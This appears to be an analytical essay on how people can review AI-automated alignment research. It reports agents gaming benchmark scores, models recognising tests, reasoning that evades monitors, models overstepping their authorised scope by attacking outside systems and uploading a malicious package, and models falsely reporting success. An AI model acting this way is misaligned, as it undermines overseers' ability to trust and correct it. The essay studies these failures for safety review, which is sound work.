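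The main study's check on general ability was weaker. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose a model follows all the instructions in 70% of the 200 IFEval prompts before training and in 58% afterwards. The intervals, about 64% to 76% and about 51% to 65%, overlap, so the method passes this test despite a drop of 12 points.

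Drops of that size occurred. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered IFEval scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The winning method for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how others measure its success, also lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten.

Each drop lay within the error bars and could be noise on its own, but all ten scores fell. If IFEval scores were equally likely to rise or fall, and the results were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. The results aren't fully independent, because some methods started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient standard, since the difference between 70% and 58% in the example above is statistically significant in an ordinary test.

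Chen and colleagues say their check can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that nothing changed. A stricter check would be practical, since the existing one takes only minutes on one GPU. With about 1,400 prompts instead of 200, the same rule would detect a drop from 70% to 65%. More prompts would not reveal changes in untested abilities, and the study tested only general knowledge, maths and following instructions.

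### How AARs gamed their scores

An agent that works for days to raise a score will find ways to raise it that nobody intended. In the April study, AARs found patterns in the maths and coding data that let them guess which solutions were correct without learning to judge them. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best by chance, and they worked out some hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the environment.

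Some obvious defences failed. Methods that relied on patterns in the maths and coding data still scored well on test questions that the team drew from a different source or a harder level, because the same patterns held there. Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

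The August set-up blocked several of these routes, and the cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed was less inventive. They found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent reran the same method in the hope of a higher score. This can work because scores vary randomly between runs. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the best of 20 runs will on average be 5.6 points above the method's true level. One lucky repeat reached the top three for its failure, but none of the 39 won. Developers can deal with this by running the winning method several more times and reporting the average.

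The 39 cases are only those that a monitor could recognise in the agents' working records. Testing the trained models would not have revealed most of them, because a model that got lucky on a test behaves well on that test. The behavioural scores were trustworthy partly because the monitor had also checked how the agents obtained them.

### Automation collapse

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more general objection in *Automation collapse*. They consider ways of automating the development of a safety method, by which they mean any procedure that takes in data and produces a capable and safe AI system. They distinguish three levels:

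| Level | Who writes the method | What humans rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans, with AI systems filling in details | An argument that the details can't make the method unsafe |
| 2 | AI systems | Experiments on the models that the method produces |
| 3 | AI systems | Experiments, plus their own reading of the method and the reasoning behind it |

They leave aside deference, in which humans trust AI systems to know when their own work is correct. Judging an AAR's work purely by behaviour is level 2.

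Suppose a developer wants to be as confident in a method written by an AI system as she would be in a good method written by humans. *Automation collapse* argues that she has two options. The first is to study what the AI researcher did and work out why its method should produce safe models, but that requires reading the method and its reasoning, which is level 3.

Otherwise, she needs a good reason to believe that the whole arrangement is safe, including the AI researcher, its environment and the final tests. In particular, she must believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model. But humans designed this arrangement, and the training method the AI researcher devises is one of the details they left open. If she can argue that the outcome would be safe however those details are filled in, she has a human-written safety method, so level 2 has become level 1.

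The collapse means that the arrangement needs the same safety argument as any other method written by humans. It isn't a reason to reject the arrangement, which might be much faster than the alternatives. The method in the August study is roughly to let five agents search for ways to train a model, keep those that raise certain benchmark scores without failing certain checks, and use the one that does best on a hidden benchmark. A reviewer would ask whether a model could pass all of that and still deceive people in other situations, and nothing the agents discover would settle that question.

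*Automation collapse* argues that a developer who thinks imperfect tests are good enough, provided the AI researcher doesn't optimise too hard against them, needs an argument for how much optimisation is safe. The audits of deception methods suggest that such an argument would be hard to make. Higher benchmark scores may have stopped making the model safer around the middle of the ranking, and nobody could have known that in advance.

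Developers who do have such an argument should ask whether it would also work for a simpler arrangement. They could train one model to rewrite prompts until another model misbehaves, instead of letting an AI researcher design any experiment to expose bad behaviour. Prompt rewriting would be easier for humans to analyse and keep secure, and it might work with weaker models.

According to the essay, reading the AI researcher's reasoning avoids the collapse but demands more of human judgement. For example, an AI researcher might present a conversation in which a model misbehaves as evidence of misalignment. If the researcher found the conversation by trying endless rewordings of a harmless prompt, the situation may be so unlikely that the misbehaviour reveals little about the model's intentions. A person would have to understand the search in detail to judge how strong the evidence was.

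One reader who commented on *Automation collapse* questions whether level 3 avoids the collapse. Another comment gives a reason to doubt that it does. Before developers can rely on people's approval of an AI system's arguments, they need to show that people approve only sound arguments, even when those arguments are unlike any that people have judged before. Human approval is then another test within a procedure that humans designed.

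This objection seems right, and it means the essay doesn't show that reading is better than testing. Both methods need an argument for their own reliability: for testing, that the tests cover the situations that matter, and for reading, that the readers notice important flaws.

According to a further comment, the argument for tests is hard to make because experiments alone can't easily establish the limits of a model's behaviour when it can face so many inputs and take so many actions. A model that passes every test may still fail in use, just as a dataset may contain problems that a sample missed. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still plausible, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million tasks. Even this figure holds only if the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will face in use.

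### What Anthropic's tests missed

Real use can differ from tests in ways nobody has thought of. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

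Anthropic says that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier tests had found milder forms of the same recklessness and tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. But the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

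A decision during the development of Mythos 5 is even more relevant to choosing between an AAR's methods. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first practised on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was not trained on these tasks, and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

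Anthropic now thinks removing those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. A reviewer who had asked what the tasks were for might have given them more weight than the test scores suggested. But there was weak evidence at the time that the tasks made the model lazy, so reviewing the idea would not necessarily have led to a better decision.

Once the company knew what to look for, it could use tests to distinguish between its models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A copy of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released version, averaging 2.8 compared with 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

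### When a model recognises the test

Tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested, because it could behave well only when it detects a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI's evaluations found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. The newer model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that alignment has worsened, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

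An AAR could make the problem worse by accident. A method that made a model better at spotting audits would raise the model's audit scores, so the search would keep that method. In the experiments that optimised Petri's scores, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased signs of evaluation awareness. Their judge looked for these signs in the audit conversations, so it could miss a model that recognised the test without saying so.

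The incidents at Anthropic complicate the usual assumption that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation and continued its attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

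In the simulated exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A test may make a model look safer than it is, because it behaves better than it otherwise would, or more dangerous, because it sees no harm in attacking a fake company.

### A release that tests stopped

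OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence for behavioural testing. The company planned to release the model in October 2026 but scrapped the release in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says in the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* that the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

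According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI stopped the launch before it knew what had made the model worse, and planned to investigate afterwards. A reviewer who insisted on finding the faulty idea or dataset first would have had no grounds to object yet. The tests also found an improvement and a regression that may be connected, since a model that pushes through obstacles to finish its work may also override a user's limits.

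A good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor, even when the two are closely related. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet staying within scope was one of the problems with this model, the next version.

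Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI said the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1. Tests can show that a model has a fault, but people still decide how much of it to accept.

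### Better tests, internal evidence and monitoring

Defenders of behavioural review can answer each of these failures with a better test. Anthropic has added simulated versions of the incidents to its standard pre-release tests, and is extending its audits to impossible tasks, groups of agents and sessions of thousands of turns. Developers can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated deployment, using internal traffic from the company's coding agent, Codex.

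But developers built several of these tests after the failure they test for. One way to check a test before a failure occurs is to run it on a model with a known fault. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs. This showed that the simulation could provoke an attack, which makes the production models' result more informative. Before relying on an AAR's evaluations, developers could similarly train models with various hidden faults and count how many the evaluations catch. This would provide some of the safety argument that *Automation collapse* calls for, though only for faults similar to the ones they planted.

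Behavioural experiments can also test explanations. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed the session from points during the attack and changed what the model saw. Without changes, the model went on to interact with the company's system in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years lowered this only to 67%. A banner forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's actions evidently depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the company was real.

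Evidence from inside the model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the models' internal activations during the incidents and found signs that some of their stated reasons were rationalisations. In some cases, Mythos 5's statements may have been more confident than its internal state. The company calls this evidence weak. It is useful alongside the replays but is not enough on its own to justify approving a model.

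The remaining defence is to keep monitoring a model after testing ends. Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can stop a session, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews sessions afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

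Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident with an internal research model, the same monitor detected the harm only because the model had described it, and flagged none of the actions. Developers may need one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the actions. Monitors that read the reasoning may also become less useful. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

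Monitoring works best when there is time to intervene. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had many chances to stop them. There are fewer chances to stop an AAR from producing a flawed dataset for the next model, because it can do so without doing anything that looks like an attack. The new model may then be in use for months before it misbehaves.

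## How well humans can judge AI-produced research

All three positions on what humans should review depend on how well people judge research, because someone has to decide whether a summary's argument holds, an odd training example is dangerous, a test score is good enough, or a monitor's alert matters. If people misjudge AI-produced research in consistent ways, showing them something different may only change which mistakes they make.

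*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that they will misjudge it, even if the AI researchers are not trying to sabotage anything.

### Errors that nobody notices

The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria, and experts agree on whether it was done correctly. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem mainly when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and adding reviewers then helps little if they all share the same bias.

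People have to judge what a proxy reveals, such as how much they can infer from an honesty benchmark score about a more capable model with something to gain by lying. Routine work involves similar decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a conversation and which results to present. A person who approves the final score accepts all of those choices, mostly without seeing them.

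Human researchers make errors of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people miss, and solutions for superhuman systems may depend on arguments that nobody can follow. AIs will also make some errors that no human would. In the paper's example, an agent tests a model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer checking the experiment's logic might never look at the file name.

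AI agents also produce more research, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are more likely than separate people to make the same errors.

The paper supports these reasons with arguments but doesn't measure how much each one matters. Some apply less to the AARs built so far. For example, the August agents gained nothing by impressing their reviewer after it had approved a method.

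There is better evidence that models make false claims about their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about an open research question.

### Ten studies and one assumption

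A developer deciding whether to release a model will usually have many studies to consider. Suppose ten studies each conclude that the model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a probability of 0.05 of being false, and that every study is wrong if it is. The probability that all ten are wrong is then at least 0.05, which is 500 million times higher. In general, if the assumption is false with probability a, and each of n studies otherwise goes wrong independently with probability q, the probability that all of them are wrong is

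a + (1 − a)qⁿ

If each study's overall error rate stays at 0.1, q must be about 0.053. The second term is then negligible, and more studies that share the assumption would not reduce the first term.

Checking the studies one at a time barely changes the chance that they are all wrong. If checking halves q, the chance of an error specific to one study, each study's chance of being wrong falls from 10% to about 7.5%, but the chance that they are all wrong stays at about 5%. Testing the shared assumption would halve that 5% if it halved a, the chance that the assumption is false.

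*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of why AI agents behave as they do. A reader could recognise a named theory, but some connections are harder to see. Three results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins, knowing how one landed does not help predict how the other landed or whether the two match, but any two of these three facts determine the third.

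Studies can also suddenly come to share a weakness. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had left this possibility out of scope could fail together.

The August study contains a shared dependency that is easy to see, because all its main Petri audits relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Engineers have proposed mapping such dependencies with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which claims depend on which others and attach probabilities to them. But a network can include only dependencies that somebody has noticed. Compactification could also help by leaving people with fewer studies to combine.

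### Where Carlsmith expects human judgement to work

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate some kinds of alignment research much better than others. He classifies research by how people check it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy |
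| Normal science | They ask whether experiments were sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts | Finding out why training on insecure code has broader effects |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it, without an experiment or proof to settle the matter | Judging a plan for controlling systems that do not exist yet |

Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations.

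A clear metric makes evaluation relatively easy. For normal science, Carlsmith relies on the historical record, in which experts in fields such as physics and biology have often reached agreement and made clear progress. He attributes this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can run experiments at computer speed and can examine and change the inside of the system they are studying.

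Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate other sciences, and will need better ways to evaluate that work. Alignment researchers could use the same methods. Carlsmith warns that these methods may be developed too late, and that a mistake in a safety argument could do far more harm than a failed training run.

His goal is also less demanding than evaluating superintelligent research. He aims to get AI systems to do alignment work as well as top human experts, and then use a great deal of that work to solve the harder problems.

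When people cannot judge an AI's research directly, they can study how its abilities and behaviour carry over from work they can judge to work they cannot. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3.

A convincing paper is also weaker evidence if the researcher could easily make a false result look convincing. Similarly, a detailed and consistent alibi is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, but much weaker evidence from a superintelligence that could easily invent one.

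Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. use physics to support their arguments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis et al. take this as evidence that expert judgement can be badly wrong, but they agree that repeated testing has generally corrected errors in physics. They doubt that alignment researchers can rely on the same process, because the decisive test might be the release of a dangerous system.

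Carlsmith's optimism is convincing for questions such as whether a training method reduces sycophancy in an existing model, but less so for predicting how a more capable model would behave if it had a real opportunity to seize power. He accepts that any safety case (an argument that a system is safe enough to use) is partly conceptual, but hopes that automated empirical research can improve the methods for evaluating conceptual work. That requires people to first notice the judgements hidden in the empirical research.

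### Two AI-written papers and their expert reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers that humans had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An AI agent tried to answer each question without seeing the human paper. An author of that paper, who was unusually well qualified to judge the agent's work, then reviewed it.

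One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data has changed from the kind a model is prepared for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, as the August AARs did. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and separate computing power for experiments.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and then wrote up much weaker results.

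The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals from inside the model without success, and concluded that no useful signal of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact. He also found the writing "dense and heavily hedged", although Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents to make their papers more accessible.

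This is a sample of two. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A further run on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but developers have released stronger models since.

The contrast with the August study still fits Carlsmith's distinction. The same model beat the best human proposals on seven failures when it could see benchmark scores, but did poor work when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer. However, this is evidence about AI ability as well as human judgement.

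The experts easily recognised bad research, which is mildly reassuring. But Bowkis and colleagues are worried about research that looks good but is wrong, and neither of these papers looked good. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, an advantage few people reviewing an AAR's work will have.

Ordinary peer review is less consistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same human-written papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated. These figures suggest that one reviewer's approval is weak evidence of quality, even in a field with plenty of experiments. They do not measure how often reviewers miss errors, because reviewers can agree that a paper is correct and still disagree about whether it deserves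 publication.

### The experiment on misleading answers

An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to spot. People judged a model's answers to questions about long stories and its solutions to programming problems. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, could read the story or run the program, and earned more for correct judgements.

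Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but the judges approved more of its work. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers from the original model and 65% from the trained one. On programming, the rate at which they accepted wrong solutions rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model invented or selectively quoted evidence for its answers, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to use.

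A re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before showing them to the model. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

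The re-examination gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When the team cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though the original effect did not return. The newer model or the added reasoning may therefore have mattered too.

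The re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups in the 2024 study and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The study's first author said the reward model's limited information was intentional, because human judges in earlier work had also lacked access to the whole story. According to the re-examination, those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked.

The human errors in the 2024 study were real, but it is unclear whether a sensible training process would produce a model that causes them. The re-examination accepts that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and reports that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

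How the team found these problems matters for choosing what to review. The published paper did not mention the shortened stories. The team became suspicious because their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and they found the cause by reading the code.

### AI help for human judges

AI reviewers might have found the fault sooner. A commenter on the LessWrong post *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf* says Claude Fable 5 found truncated inputs and several other possible bugs in the original code. However, the commenter had not checked these findings, and the post had already reported the truncation.

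Kirgis and colleagues provide a more useful comparison between AI and human reviewers. Their agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It also made many of the criticisms that the human experts made later:

| Human expert's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
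|---|---|
| A few failed signals cannot show that none would work | Six failed statistics do not rule out an advantage |
| The main personality traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| One of the measures may be circular | A fixed list of words may measure the topic instead of verbosity |
| The writing hides what the agent did | A long, hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |

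The AI reviewer mixed these serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. It also usually recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents relied too heavily on its opinion. Since both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

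A list of criticisms like this would save a human reviewer time, but she would still have to do the least clear-cut part of the work, deciding which ones were fatal.

Debate, a more ambitious form of help, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers and narrow their disagreement until a human can settle it by judging one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can handle an overall safety assessment. The crucial point might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the model a company wants to release, and experts could easily disagree about that. Debate also tends to break a claim into a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results whose errors may be related.

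Carlsmith suggests testing methods for judging AI-produced research on questions where researchers already know the right answer. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help makes people better at finding them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having some agents hide errors in a collection of papers while other agents help people search for them.

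These experiments should compare people using AI help with similar people working alone. They should also include cases in which every paper shares one false assumption, because a method that finds mistakes in individual papers could still miss a shared one.

### What mathematics has that alignment lacks

Mathematicians have a much better way to check AI-produced work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, written largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, people can know that the formal statement has been proved without trusting the AI that wrote the proof or following its reasoning.

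The unformalised results are less secure. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. A reviewer who checked only those two might have missed the source of the problem. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

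Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number of problems attempted at roughly 4,000. If the model wrote a convincing but false proof for just 1% of the 3,600 or so it could not solve, that would be about 36 false results, nearly a tenth as many as the 372 groups OpenAI published. Selecting the best of many alignment experiments carries a similar risk.

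In August, OpenAI said that its model had formalised all ten of the results it was releasing, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. When it released 372 groups of results in October, fewer than half had complete formal proofs, even though mathematics has the best checking tools of any field.

Formal checking also leaves some work for people. Someone has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. Someone also has to check whether the written paper describes the proof that the computer verified.

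In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who read only the paper would have studied an argument that Lean had not checked.

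A correct proof may also be useless to people who want to learn from it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified.

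Alignment has these problems too, and it has no proof checker for its central question. "This model will not deceive its users" is not a precise statement that a computer can prove about billions of weights. A program can calculate a benchmark score correctly, but people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures honesty. Mathematicians make a similar judgment when they decide whether a statement in Lean matches the original problem, though they usually have precise definitions to compare. Mistakes are also easier to undo in mathematics. OpenAI could withdraw a false proof the next day, but a company might not be able to undo what a misaligned model had already done.

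### Which findings favour which kind of review

The calculation about correlated evidence supports reviewing ideas. A reader is more likely to notice a shared assumption in ten clear summaries than in ten datasets or ten test scores. This works only if the summaries state their assumptions, so developers should require that.

The danger of persuasive errors is a reason to review artifacts and behaviour. If developers train AARs to win approval, that training is likely to affect the text of their summaries most. A reviewer can guard against this by examining raw data and choosing some of the tests. The 2024 experiment supports reviewing both artifacts and behaviour, because strange behaviour showed that something was wrong and the code showed what it was. The Navier–Stokes case also favours reviewing artifacts, because readers could not tell from the paper whether its argument was the one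 the computer had checked.

The two rejected papers are evidence for reviewing ideas. The reviewers found faulty reasoning and poor choices of data by reading, and no benchmark could have shown whether the agents had answered the research question. But the reviewers knew the subject extremely well, so the result is weaker evidence of what a hurried reviewer would find.

Carlsmith's distinctions suggest reviewing different kinds of research differently. When there is a good metric, behaviour is the natural thing to judge. In normal science, a reviewer needs to understand the idea well enough to ask for an experiment that could refute it. In conceptual research, she may have only the argument to judge, and human judgement has its weakest record here.

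The mathematics results show that when a computer can check the details, people should make sure it is checking the right thing. For an AAR judged on a benchmark, people should read the benchmark's questions and scoring rules before they look at the AAR's score.

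## Whether each kind of review requires slower AI development

Whether review slows AI development depends on what people review, how many candidates they look at, and whether the next step has to wait for them. A person has to check a benchmark's questions only once, however many methods the agents then try on it, but has to read each new dataset.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent tests 50 datasets in 60 hours, roughly as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it repaired the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If each dataset takes 40 hours to read, reading all of them takes 2,000 hours. A person who works eight hours a day can read for only 20 hours in that 60-hour period, so the developer would need 100 people to keep up. Reading only the winning dataset would take one person 40 hours.

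The gap is just as wide for ideas. At an hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to review the August study's 1,601 mini-papers, but ten hours to review the ten winning methods. Reviewing behaviour would take about 17 hours if each of the ten failures had four benchmarks and a person read 25 answers per benchmark at a minute per answer. It would take no longer if the agents tried ten times as many methods.

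| What people review, for ten failures | Every candidate | Winners only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, at an hour per mini-paper | 1,601 hours | 10 hours |
| Datasets, at 40 hours each and 50 per failure | 20,000 hours | 400 hours |
| Benchmark answers, at a minute each | 17 hours | 17 hours |

How much review slows development depends as much on whether the agent has to wait for it as on how many hours it takes. One person needs five working days to read a winning dataset. A cycle that took two and a half days takes seven and a half if the agent can't start its next search until she finishes, or five if it can search while she reads. If two people share the reading, the agent never has to wait, but each result still arrives two and a half days later than it would without review.

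Such searches are only a small part of developing a new model. Suppose everything else takes 12 weeks, and ten people then spend a week reading the ten winning datasets. Review adds about 8% to the total. But if AI makes everything except the reading s times faster, the total in weeks is

12/s + 1

The week of reading makes the work take a third longer when s is 4 and twice as long when s is 12. A review that adds almost no time today could therefore become the main delay even if nobody makes it stricter.

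### What reading only the winners misses

Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cheating attempts, none of which won its search. A person who read only the ten winning methods would have had no reason to suspect the agents of cheating.

Reviewers can also use the losing attempts to judge how much to trust a winner. Suppose one dataset closes 65% of a safety gap, while four almost identical ones close 20%. The winner's score is probably partly luck, or depends on a detail that could change when developers use the dataset on another model. Reviewers couldn't learn this from reading the winning dataset alone.

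A reviewer could read the winners in full and take a random sample of the rest. With 39 cheating attempts among 1,601, a sample of 100 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. She would need the agents' working records as well as their mini-papers, and would have to recognise the cheating. At an hour each, reviewing the sample would take two and a half working weeks.

### Why more reviewers may not help

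A developer can divide the work of catching errors more easily than the work of deciding where the research should go next. If 33 people each read one or two of 50 datasets, they can reject the bad ones, but none of them knows what all 50 have in common. Someone would have to combine their findings, and that person's knowledge of the field grows with experience.

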